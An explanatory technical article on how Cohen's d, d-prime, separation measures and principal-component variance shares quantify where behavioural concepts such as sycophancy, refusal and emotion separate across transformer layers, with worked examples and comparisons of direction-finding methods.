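# Cohen's d and variance explained as measures of concept separation across transformer layers

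## How a behavioural concept becomes a direction in activation space

Cohen's d and the variance share are statistics that researchers compute on a language model's internal activations, usually once per layer, to find where in the model a behavioural concept is detectable. The concept might be sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), deception, or the refusal of a request. Cohen's d divides the distance between two group averages by the spread within the groups. The variance share is the fraction of total variation that lies along one direction, usually the direction of greatest variation. Both are easy to compute, but it is harder to turn the concept into something measurable. Researchers have to collect texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, run them through the model, decide which of its many internal vectors to keep, and choose a direction to measure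 along.

### The residual stream and its clouds of points

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on one token at a time. Both steps add their output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a token after a given layer as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward steps up to and including that layer. Below, "activation" means this vector at one token and one layer. It typically has several thousand entries.

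A fifty-token text therefore has fifty activations at every layer, and the researcher must pick one or combine them. Many pick the last token, usually because attention lets it carry information from everything before it, the reason given in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025). The main alternative is to average over tokens. The choice can change which concept the researcher measures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the fixed template text that follows it in the same prompts. At the end of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the template, they cluster by whether the model refuses the request, and the two groupings do not always match.

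Activation vectors of length D from a few hundred texts, one per text, form a cloud of points in D-dimensional space. The mean is the cloud's centre, and the D × D covariance matrix Σ describes its shape. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu, and the total variance, summed over all coordinates, is the trace, tr Σ.

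For two groups of texts, the within-group covariance W is the average of the two groups' covariances, each computed around that group's own mean. The total covariance Σ is computed over all the texts around their common mean, without using the labels. If the groups are the same size and Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between their means, then Σ = W + ¼ΔΔᵀ. A larger gap between the means therefore increases the variance in Σ along Δ but does not change W.

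### Contrast sets

A contrast set is two groups of texts meant to differ only in whether the behavioural concept is present. How close the groups come to this depends on how the set is built.

The most closely matched texts come from multiple-choice questions, where only the answer letter changes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; option A consents and option B does not. They run the question twice, once with each letter at the end, and record the activation at the letter. The letter itself also affects the activations, which always separate into an A cluster and a B cluster whatever the question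 is about. Panickssery and colleagues therefore look for a further separation by behaviour, which in their data emerges about a third of the way through the layers. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, balance the options so that A shows the behaviour as often as B does, which cancels the letter's effect in the group means.

For free-text answers, Hundia and colleagues use two opposite system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the conversation. One tells the model to always agree with the user and to put being agreeable ahead of being correct. The other puts honesty and accuracy first. Under both, the user suggests that people who take vitamins don't need exercise and asks for an opinion. The model writes a warm endorsement under the first prompt and a polite correction under the second. The researchers then try recording activations in three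 places: the average over the reply's tokens, the last token of the reply, and the last token before the reply begins. They remove the system prompt before recording the first two, but they have to leave it in for the third. The two groups of activations recorded before the reply therefore differ in the wording of the instruction as well as in what the model is about to do.

They had first tried having a second model edit an ordinary reply into one that shows the behaviour. This worked poorly for these concepts because the ordinary reply may already be sycophantic, which leaves no contrast between the two replies.

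Work on refusal usually contrasts harmful requests with benign ones, such as "Write a phishing email to a bank's customers" and "Write a reminder email to a bank's customers". The researcher relies on the model to refuse the first request and carry out the second, rather than scripting its responses. Because the requests also differ in subject matter, this contrast mixes up harmfulness with refusal.

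Stories suit traits and states that no single answer expresses. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. A story for "afraid" might follow someone who hears a window break downstairs. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) recounts that the prompt bans the emotion's name and its direct synonyms so that the activations reflect the emotion and not the word for it. In that paper's replication data, 493 of 1,300 generated texts failed the check, almost all because they named an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues average the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They contrast each emotion with the mean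 over the different emotions, since they have no opposite group. They also remove the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text to eliminate influences unrelated to emotion.

These recipes can give different directions for the same concept. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied seven prompt formats to the same samples in 36 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. A phrase like "the model's sycophancy direction" is therefore shorthand for the direction that one contrast set yields at one layer and one token position.

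### Three ways to get a direction

A concept direction is a unit vector in activation space that stands in for the concept at one layer.

The **difference of means** method subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's and scales the result to length 1. If the texts come in pairs, averaging the paired differences gives the same direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the unscaled mean difference is the best single vector, in average squared error, to add to each activation without the behaviour to approximate its partner with the behaviour. The method does not use the within-group covariance W, so a coordinate with a large gap between the means counts heavily even if it is very noisy.

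In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use the **first principal component of paired differences**. They subtract the activations within each pair, normalise the differences, and take the direction along which they vary most. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough, and the pairs could even be random and unlabelled. Labels are needed only at the end, to choose the direction's sign, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The method maximises variance, and whether that variance is related to the concept depends on the pairs. In an extreme case described by Im and Li, if every pair differed by the same vector and was subtracted in the same order, the differences would have no variance and the component would be undefined. Zou and colleagues avoid this for behaviours by flipping the sign of every other difference. In real corrigibility data, Im and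 Li found that the two groups separated along a line nearly perpendicular to the component.

**Classifier weights.** A probe is a classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and its weights are the direction. The weights are commonly fitted by logistic regression, which makes the predicted probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The Fisher discriminant is a closely related method with an explicit formula, W⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference of the group means and W is the within-group covariance. It maximises the variance of the score between groups relative to its variance within them. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches the Fisher direction as the amount of data grows. The Fisher direction differs from the difference of means only by the factor W⁻¹,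 which turns it away from noisy coordinates.

The three methods can give very different directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two coordinates matter and that they vary independently within each group. The first tracks reply length, on which sycophantic replies score 2 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 4 in each group. The second tracks agreement with the user, where the gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The difference of means points along (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the length axis. The Fisher discriminant divides each gap by the variance on its axis, which gives a direction at 88 degrees, almost pure agreement. If the two replies in each pair are otherwise unrelated, the order of subtraction is shuffled and nothing is normalised, the principal component is at 3 degrees, almost pure length. The difference of means is the right choice for measuring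 the average change from one group to the other, and the discriminant for sorting new replies. The principal component would point mostly along the agreement axis only if the replies in each pair were so similar in length that they differed mainly in agreement. This fits Zou and colleagues' observation that pairing helps when the two texts are alike apart from the concept.

In real models, the difference of means and the probe often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over layers, for a Llama model and a Qwen model. For compassion it was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, the latter equivalent to an angle of about 37 degrees. The two groups also separated poorly for honesty on Qwen, and one would expect a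 gap there because a classifier trained on overlapping groups adjusts its direction to reduce its errors.

Another problem for probes is that W has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker instead use (W + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant they choose. As λ becomes very large, the resulting direction approaches that of the difference of means. The penalty on large weights in logistic regression has a similar effect. If the training examples are perfectly separable, shrinking that penalty moves the probe direction toward the one that leaves the widest margin between the groups. A report of a probe direction is therefore incomplete unless it gives the penalty.

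Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a concept direction u to the activations while the model runs, h → h + αu. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, h → h − (uᵀh)u.

### Layer numbers and an invented example

A 32-layer model has 33 places to record the residual stream: the embedding and the output of each layer. Some tools count the embedding as layer 0. Hugging Face's Transformers library does this when it returns a model's hidden states, so its entry 1 is the output of the first layer. Others number the first layer 0. Sadeghi and Becker do this, so their "layer 14 of 32" is the output of the fifteenth layer. An error of one layer can matter. In their refusal data, Panickssery and colleagues saw the behavioural clusters appear suddenly at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with none yet visible at layer 9. Two groups with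 different conventions could report the same finding under different layer numbers, or steer one layer earlier than they intended.

Suppose researchers want to study sycophancy in a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries. They write 100 questions in which a user states a mistaken opinion, and pair each question with one sycophantic reply and one candid reply, giving 100 examples in each group. They record the residual stream at the last token of every reply. The embedding is layer 0 and the transformer layers are numbered 1 to 32, so layer 16 has a relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of 0.5.

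Every layer now yields a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns. The scatter of each group's 100 points around their mean spans at most 99 dimensions, so W covers at most 198, and the data show no within-group spread in the remaining 3,898 or more. The researchers compute the difference-of-means direction at each layer. They want to know how well the sycophantic and candid replies separate along it, compared with the scatter inside each group, and whether a single direction carries much of the variation or hundreds of directions share it.

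## Cohen's d along a concept direction

For one layer and one concept direction u, the researchers compute Cohen's d in four steps.

1. Multiply the 4,096 entries of each reply's activation h by the matching entries of u and add up the results. This projection, z = uᵀh, turns each reply into a single number.
2. Average the projections within each group to get m₁ for the sycophantic replies and m₀ for the candid ones.
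3. Compute the variance of the projections within each group, s₁² and s₀², and pool them: s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2), where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. If the groups are the same size, this is the average of the two variances.
4. Divide the gap between the means by the pooled standard deviation: d = (m₁ − m₀) / s.

Suppose that at layer 16 the sycophantic replies have a mean projection of 9 with variance 5, and the candid replies have a mean of 3 with variance 3. The pooled variance is 4, the pooled standard deviation is 2, and d = (9 − 3)/2 = 3. If the researchers had fixed u before seeing these 200 replies, the standard error of d would be about 0.21, so the true value would probably lie between 2.6 and 3.4.

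Because d is a ratio, multiplying every activation by ten leaves it unchanged. This makes d more useful than the raw gap for comparing layers, since activations tend to grow in norm as each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The sign of d shows which group has the higher mean. When the sign of the direction is arbitrary, as with a principal component, researchers report |d|.

For groups of equal size, Cohen's d along a direction u is d(u) = uᵀΔ / √(uᵀWu), where Δ is the difference between the group means and W is the within-group covariance. The same two groups can therefore have different values of d along different directions. In the earlier two-coordinate example of reply length and agreement, d is 0.51 along the principal component of the paired differences, 0.62 along the difference-of-means direction and 2.06 along the Fisher discriminant. The Fisher discriminant gives the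 largest possible d for a given Δ and W, equal to √(ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ), also called the Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of direction can also change which concepts look best separated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on 36 multiple-choice datasets, computed the ratio along the difference of means, the Fisher discriminant and the weights of a logistic regression. The ranking of datasets by the difference of means correlated significantly with the ranking by logistic regression, but not with the ranking by the Fisher discriminant. Overfitting may explain some of that disagreement, because Braun fitted the discriminant to the same 1,000 activations per dataset that he then projected onto it. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points.

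### One ratio with two names

Cohen's d is named after Jacob Cohen, a psychologist who worked on statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. Power depends on the number of subjects and the size of the effect. Cohen needed a measure of effect size without units so that the same tables would work for reaction times, test scores or anything else. A standard two-group test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.5 with 64 subjects per group. For d = 0.2, the same test needs about 390 per group to reach the same power.

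Signal detection theory uses the same ratio under the name d′ ("d-prime"), or discriminability index. The theory describes an observer, such as a radar operator, who must decide whether a noisy display contains a signal. The observer's internal response is higher on average when the signal is present, and d′ is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. An experimenter can't see the internal response and must infer d′ from the observer's answers. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate). An observer who reports a signal on 84% of the trials that have one and on 16% of those that don't has a d′ of about 2. Researchers studying a language model can read the projections directly, so they calculate d′ from the means and variances.

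Braun and colleagues define it as

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²)),

which equals |d| when the groups are the same size. If the sizes differ, d gives more weight to the variance of the larger group, while d′ weights both equally. With 300 examples of variance 1, 100 examples of variance 9 and a gap of 4, d is 2.31 and d′ is 1.79.

Braun and colleagues rescale the projections in their plots so that the two means sit at −1 and +1. The gap between the means is then 2 for every dataset, so d′ depends only on the spread of the two distributions. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4.

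### From d to error rates

If both groups are normal, equally common and equally spread, d determines how accurately a single cut-off can sort them. The best cut-off is halfway between the means. Each mean lies d/2 standard deviations from it, so a share Φ(d/2) of each group falls on the correct side.

That accuracy depends on the cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply has a higher projection than a randomly chosen candid one. The difference between the two projections, measured in within-group standard deviations, has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the area is Φ(d/√2).

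| d | Accuracy at the midpoint, Φ(d/2) | Errors per 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve, Φ(d/√2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 401 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 309 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 159 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 67 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 6 | 0.9998 |

Going from d = 1 to d = 2 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. Going from 3 to 5 adds only 6 points, and going from 5 to 7 adds about half a point. The ROC area levels off even sooner. This makes d useful for comparing layers where a classifier makes almost no mistakes, because d can still differ between them. But a large difference in d may have no practical meaning. On a test set of 200 replies, a classifier should make about one error at a layer with d = 5 and almost certainly none at a layer with d = 7, so the test would hardly distinguish them.

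Other summaries of separation add little to d when the groups are normal with equal spread. The overlap coefficient, the area shared by the two distributions, is 2Φ(−d/2). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, is 2Φ(d/2) − 1. Real projections may not be normal, but in Braun's 36 datasets d′ correlated significantly with both measures and with the ROC area.

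### A check on four models

In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report both d and a classifier's accuracy for harmful versus benign prompts in four open models, which allows a rough test of the conversion. They estimated the direction from half of the prompts and measured d on the held-out half. The accuracy comes from a logistic regression probe with five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves as the test set for a probe trained on the rest. The predicted accuracies below are Φ(d/2), with ranges calculated from the confidence interval for d.

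| Model | Held-out d (95% interval) | Predicted accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23 (2.96–3.51) | 94.7% (93.1–96.0%) | 93.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.97 (2.68–3.24) | 93.1% (91.0–94.7%) | 95.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.71 (2.50–2.95) | 91.2% (89.4–93.0%) | 90.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 (2.56–3.12) | 92.5% (90.0–94.1%) | 92.6% |

For three of the models, the predicted accuracy is within about one percentage point of the probe's accuracy. Sampling error alone could explain gaps of that size, since the standard error of an accuracy near 93% on 1,000 prompts is 0.8 points. Qwen's probe does 2.8 points better than predicted, which is too large a gap for sampling error alone to explain.

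Lee and colleagues don't specify the probe's input, but a linear probe normally uses every dimension of the activation, while d uses only one projection. An ideal probe with access to every dimension would do at least as well as a cut-off along one direction. It could do better if other directions also helped to distinguish the prompts, which may be what happens in Qwen. A probe fitted to limited data can still do slightly worse than the cut-off, as those for Llama and Mistral do. Qwen also has the most accurate probe, although Llama has the highest d.

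The test is undemanding because all four predictions lie between 91% and 95%. Much larger values of d would be harder to check. With chat formatting, Lee and colleagues report a peak d of 7.35 for the same Qwen model, selected as the highest value across layers and components. If the groups were normally distributed, this would imply about one error in 8,400 prompts, so their 1,000 prompts would probably contain none.

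### Why Cohen's labels do not carry over

Cohen suggested calling d = 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these as conventions for behavioural scientists who had no better basis for judging an effect, and gave the difference in height between 13- and 18-year-old girls as an example of a large one. Height is defined before anyone looks at the data, and it varies between people for many reasons unrelated to age.

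Cohen's d tends to be large along a concept direction because researchers choose the direction, from a space of thousands of dimensions, to separate the two groups. Some direction will nearly always separate them well, and d is even higher on the examples used to find it. The contrast is also artificial, since two system prompts with opposite instructions should produce a much larger difference than exists between ordinary replies that happen to be more or less sycophantic. Among 14 models that Lee and colleagues tested on held-out prompts, the lowest d was 1.69, more than twice Cohen's threshold for a large effect.

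Cohen's effect-size labels are also a poor guide to whether a direction is useful. At d = 0.8, a cut-off at the midpoint sorts 66% of examples correctly. An effect of that size could be important for a teaching method, but a deception monitor that misclassified a third of cases would be of little use. It makes more sense to judge d against the error rate acceptable for the application and the values the same procedure gives when the examples' class labels are shuffled.

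### Three measures that resemble d

Researchers sometimes use "Cohen's d" or "separation" for quantities that differ from the ratio above.

#### Paired d

When texts come in pairs, one can subtract the two projections within each pair and divide the mean of the differences by their standard deviation. The numerator is the same as for the ordinary d. The denominator is smaller when the two texts in a pair tend to have high or low projections together. If both groups have the same variance and the correlation between partners is r, then

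paired d = d / √(2(1 − r)).

Ordinary d and paired d are equal at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, which is plausible when two replies differ in only a few words, an ordinary d of 1 becomes a paired d of 2.24.

If the paired differences are normally distributed, Φ(paired d) is the probability that the sycophantic reply to a question has a higher projection than the candid reply to the same question, which is 99% in this example. When the sycophantic and candid replies are to different questions, the corresponding probability is the ROC area, 76%. A monitor that scores one reply at a time can't compare it with the other reply to the same question, so the ordinary d is the relevant measure.

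#### d for each neuron

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate d for each feed-forward neuron rather than along a concept direction. They compare 1,000 pairs of texts that show a high or low level of a personality trait, such as neuroticism. They keep the neurons with |d| above 0.8 and a large absolute difference in mean activation, which leaves about 0.5% of neurons to intervene on.

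Zheng and colleagues label the 0.8 cut-off "Statistical Significance", but d doesn't measure significance. For two independent groups of n examples, the usual test statistic is t = d√(n/2), which grows with n. With 1,000 examples per group, a neuron with d = 0.1 has t = 2.2 and passes the conventional 5% threshold. With ten per group, a neuron with d = 0.8 has t = 1.8 and does not pass. The cut-off instead selects neurons with large differences between the groups, which is sensible when the plan is to change only a few neurons.

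Cohen's d can be high along a direction even when it is low for every individual neuron. Suppose 100 neurons vary independently, with equal variance and a d of 0.2 each. No single neuron comes near the cut-off, but d is 2 along the direction that weights them all equally. This is because the difference between the means grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

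#### Separation S

In a study of how concepts develop over the layers of 35 models, Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measures separation as

S = ‖Δ‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)),

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The numerator is the distance between the group means, and the denominator is the total spread within the groups, summed over all dimensions. Since W is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₀, S = ‖Δ‖ / √(tr W). Along the difference-of-means direction, d = ‖Δ‖ / √(uᵀWu). The two measures therefore have the same numerator, but d counts only the variance along the line between the means.

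If the variance is the same in every direction, S is d divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, S is d/64, so a d of 2 corresponds to an S of about 0.03. Neither the table of error rates nor Cohen's labels apply to S.

When variance differs between directions, there is no fixed conversion between Cohen's d and variance explained. The hypothetical layers below each have 4,096 dimensions and a distance of 2 between the means. The figures ignore sampling error.

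| Layer | Variance along the mean difference | Total within-group variance | S | d | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4,096 | 0.031 | 2 | 84% |
| B | 0.25 | 4,096 | 0.031 | 4 | 98% |
| C | 16 | 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 60% |
| D | 1 | 16,384 | 0.016 | 2 | 84% |

Layers A, B and C have the same S, but a cut-off along the difference of means classifies almost perfectly in B and not much better than guessing in C. Layer D is the same as A except that one coordinate, unrelated to the concept, has a very large variance. This halves S and leaves d unchanged. Layer D is realistic, since a few dimensions often account for much of the variance in the residual stream.

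Henry acknowledges this limitation, warning that two layers with equal S can differ in how well the best classifier would separate the groups. Henry chose S because it requires no training and because the Mahalanobis distance requires inverting a poorly estimated covariance matrix. That is a good reason to avoid the Mahalanobis distance, but d along the difference of means doesn't require an inverse either. d seems better for finding the layer where a concept is easiest to read off, while S measures the size of the shift between the groups relative to the other variation in the activations.

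### Separation that d does not capture

Since d uses only the means and variances of the projections, very different distributions can have the same value.

The groups may have unequal variances. If both have a mean of 0 along a direction but their standard deviations are 1 and 3, then d = 0 and a single cut-off does little better than chance. Two cut-offs, at −1.57 and 1.57, sort 74% of examples correctly, because most of the narrow group falls between them and most of the wide group falls outside. When the means also differ, the conversion from d′ to accuracy is no longer exact. With the same standard deviations and a gap of 4 between the means, d′ is 1.79, which implies 81% accuracy at the midpoint, but the actual accuracy is 86%. The conversion from d′ to the ROC area still holds for normal groups with unequal variances.

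Clusters within the groups cause a different error. Panickssery and colleagues found separate clusters for A and B at the answer letter, and a direction could pick up both the letter and the behaviour. For example, answers without the behaviour might lie at −4 for A and 2 for B, and answers with it at −2 for A and 4 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. For either letter, the behaviour would shift the projection by 2, or four standard deviations of a cluster. But each group would contain two clusters 6 apart, which would raise its standard deviation to about 3 and lower d to 0.66. That value would imply 63% accuracy, although three cut-offs, at −3, 0 and 3, would sort about 98% of answers correctly. A histogram of the projections would reveal both the clusters and any unequal variances.

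A histogram along one direction is less helpful when the best boundary between the groups is curved. For two normal groups with the same covariance matrix, the best boundary is flat, and the Fisher direction is perpendicular to it. If the covariances differ, the best boundary is a quadratic surface, such as an ellipsoid around one of the groups. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, provide software that calculates the best achievable accuracy in such cases. They convert this accuracy to the scale of d′, as 2Φ⁻¹(accuracy), and call the result the Bayes-optimal discriminability index. For the two groups with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 3, this index is 1.3, while d′ is 0.

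The difference can be much larger when there are many dimensions. Take two groups centred on the same point in 100 dimensions, one with variance 1 in every direction and the other with variance 1.5. Every direction has d = 0, but classifying examples by their distance from the centre gives about 92% accuracy. Calculating the Bayes-optimal index for real activations is difficult because it requires the full covariance matrix of each group, and 100 replies are too few to determine a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

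A simpler check is to remove differences in length between activations and see whether the separation remains. Lee and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1 before running a principal component analysis, and harmful and benign prompts still separated. Differences in length therefore can't fully explain the separation in their models.

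## The variance share of the top component

The researchers with 200 sycophantic and candid replies also want to know whether one direction carries much of the variation in their activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) answers this. It subtracts the mean, finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. The variances along these directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ, and they add up to the total variance tr Σ. The variance share of the top component is

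λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) = λ₁ / tr Σ.

Any other unit vector u also has a share of the variance, uᵀΣu / tr Σ, which can't exceed the top component's. A concept direction's share is often much smaller than the top component's.

PCA doesn't use the labels. A high share means the vectors lie mostly along one line, but the line may have nothing to do with sycophancy. What the line represents depends on which vectors go into the PCA. Researchers commonly use pooled activations, paired differences, or the mean vectors of many concepts, and the share for the same layer can be 2% with one choice and 70% with another.

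### Pooled activations and the link to d

The simplest choice is to pool the activations of both groups and ignore the labels. For groups of equal size, the earlier formula Σ = W + ¼ΔΔᵀ then gives the share of the variance that comes from the difference between the groups.

Take the axis that runs between the two means. If the means are a distance g apart and the within-group standard deviation along the axis is s, each mean lies g/2 from the centre, so the total variance along the axis is s² + g²/4. Since d = g/s, the fraction that comes from the group difference is

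(g²/4) / (s² + g²/4) = d² / (d² + 4).

This is also the squared correlation between the label and the projection. It is 20% at d = 1, 50% at d = 2 and 86% at d = 5.

In the whole space, the gap between the means is the same, but the within-group variance is tr W, the sum over all directions. The group difference therefore accounts for a fraction S² / (S² + 4) of the total variance, where S is Henry's separation measure, ‖Δ‖/√(tr W).

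Suppose the means are 3 apart, the standard deviation along the axis is 1, and the total within-group variance is 200. Then d = 3, and a cut-off at the midpoint sorts 93% of replies correctly. The group difference adds 9/4 = 2.25 to the variance, which is 69% of the variance along the axis (3.25) but 1.1% of the variance in the whole space (202.25). A paper could correctly report either percentage as the variance explained by sycophancy.

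The concept axis as a whole carries 3.25/202.25, or 1.6%, of the variance. Whether it is the top component depends on how the other 199 units of within-group variance are distributed. If they are spread evenly over 199 directions, the concept axis is the top component. If a single direction has a variance of 100, that direction is the top component with a share of 49%, although d along the concept axis is still 3. In general, if the concept axis is uncorrelated with the other directions within each group, it is the top component only when s²(1 + d²/4) is larger than the variance of every other direction.

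Unlike d, the share also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If a fraction p of the replies is sycophantic, p(1 − p) replaces ¼ in the formula for Σ. In this example, the group difference explains 69% of the variance along the axis when the groups are the same size, but 45% when 10% of the replies are sycophantic.

### Paired differences and the problem of centring

When texts come in pairs, researchers can subtract one activation from the other and run PCA on the differences. This removes whatever the two texts have in common, such as the topic of the question, but it can also remove the concept.

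Write Dᵢ for the difference in pair i, always subtracting the candid reply from the sycophantic one. The mean of these differences is Δ. Their average outer product, which measures variation around zero, has two parts:

(1/n) Σᵢ DᵢDᵢᵀ = Cov(D) + ΔΔᵀ.

Cov(D) describes how the pairs differ from one another, and ΔΔᵀ is the concept's contribution. PCA software usually subtracts the mean first, which here is Δ, so only Cov(D) is left and the top component is the direction in which the pairs differ most. This problem gets worse as the contrast set improves, and in the extreme case that Im and Li describe, nothing is left after the subtraction.

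One simple solution is to skip the centring. Another is to reverse the subtraction in half of the pairs, chosen without regard to their content. The differences then average to about zero, so centring has little effect. Reversing the sign of Dᵢ doesn't change DᵢDᵢᵀ, so the concept's contribution remains.

The alternating signs that Zou and colleagues use for behaviours have this effect. Their formula for concepts such as truthfulness has no alternating sign, but with random pairs neither class consistently comes first, so the average is again near zero. This only works if the order is arbitrary. Applying the concept formula to a file that always lists the true statement first would subtract the concept along with the average.

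Random pairing also loses the main advantage of pairing. The difference between two activations drawn independently from the pool has covariance 2Σ, twice that of the pool. Before any normalisation, PCA on these differences therefore gives the same directions and variance shares as PCA on the pooled activations, apart from sampling error. About half the pairs contain two texts of the same class, so their differences contain no contrast between the classes.

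In the example above, how much matching helps depends on the correlation between the two activations in each pair. If that correlation is r in every direction, then Cov(D) = 2(1 − r)W.

| Vectors in the PCA | Variance on the concept axis | Total variance | Share on the concept axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled activations | 3.25 | 202.25 | 1.6% |
| Differences, r = 0, order balanced | 11 | 409 | 2.7% |
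| Differences, r = 0.9, order balanced | 9.2 | 49 | 19% |
| Differences, r = 0.99, order balanced | 9.02 | 13 | 69% |
| Differences, r = 0.99, fixed order, centred | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5% |

Cohen's d is 3 in every row because the groups don't change. When the top component has a high share of the variance in paired differences, it mostly shows that the pairs differ consistently, but that difference may not be the intended one. If every sycophantic reply is 20 words longer than its partner, Δ also includes the effect of length.

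If Zou and colleagues normalise by scaling each difference to length 1, the total variance is about 1 when the order is balanced. The share along a direction is then the average squared cosine between that direction and the differences, so a share of 50% corresponds to a typical angle of about 45 degrees. Scaling also stops a few pairs with very long differences from determining the result.

### Mean vectors of many concepts

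Studies of a family of concepts often average the activations for each concept, subtract the mean over all concepts, and run PCA on the results. Averaging over n texts divides the variance within each concept by n, so with enough texts almost all the remaining variance comes from differences between concepts. The top component's share then describes how the concepts are arranged and is a poor measure of how reliably a single text could be classified.

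The number of concepts limits how low the share can go. After centring, K mean vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions, so the top component must carry at least 1/(K − 1) of the variance. With two concepts the share is 100%, whatever the model. The minimum is 20% with six concepts and 0.6% with 171.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 171 emotions on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, using the base version (without assistant training). Hollowell had Claude write a new set of stories, ran them through Gemma and computed the emotion vectors with the original method. That method removes the main directions of emotionally neutral text, enough of them to account for half of that text's variance. This step removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors, so the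 shares below are fractions of the remaining 82%.

At layer 31 of 46, the top component carried 26.7% of the variance and the second 13.4%. The original study reported about 27% and 14%. The two components roughly match valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated), the main axes psychologists use to describe human emotions. They correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the correlation held only with the full set of emotions and in late layers.

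The top component's share is only 27%, despite the layer's recognisable structure, partly because there are two axes. If a layer has variances of 40 on its first axis, 10 on its second and 50 spread over the rest, the top share is 40%. If the second axis's variance grows to 40 while everything else stays the same, the top share falls to 31%, although the layer now has two strong axes instead of one.

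Something similar may happen with depth in Gemma. In the token embeddings, before the first layer, valence correlates with the human ratings at 0.48, but arousal only at 0.18. By layer 31, the correlation for arousal is nearly as high as for valence. The arrangement of the emotions changes sharply over layers 22 to 26, then stays almost constant from layer 27 to layer 34. Choosing the layer with the highest top share could miss this stable band and select a layer where emotions differ mainly in valence. For families of concepts, it is better to report the variance shares of the first several components and what each one correlates with.

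### Concept directions with small shares

The direction in the worked example classified well with 1.6% of the variance, and real models have such directions too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic regression probes to distinguish true from false statements using activations at the last token in Meta's 32-layer chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For layer 25, they calculated the share of pooled variance along the probe's direction and the largest share along any direction perpendicular to it.

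| Task | Share along the truth direction | Largest perpendicular share | How well the probe separates true from false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts about cities joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% | ROC area near 1 |
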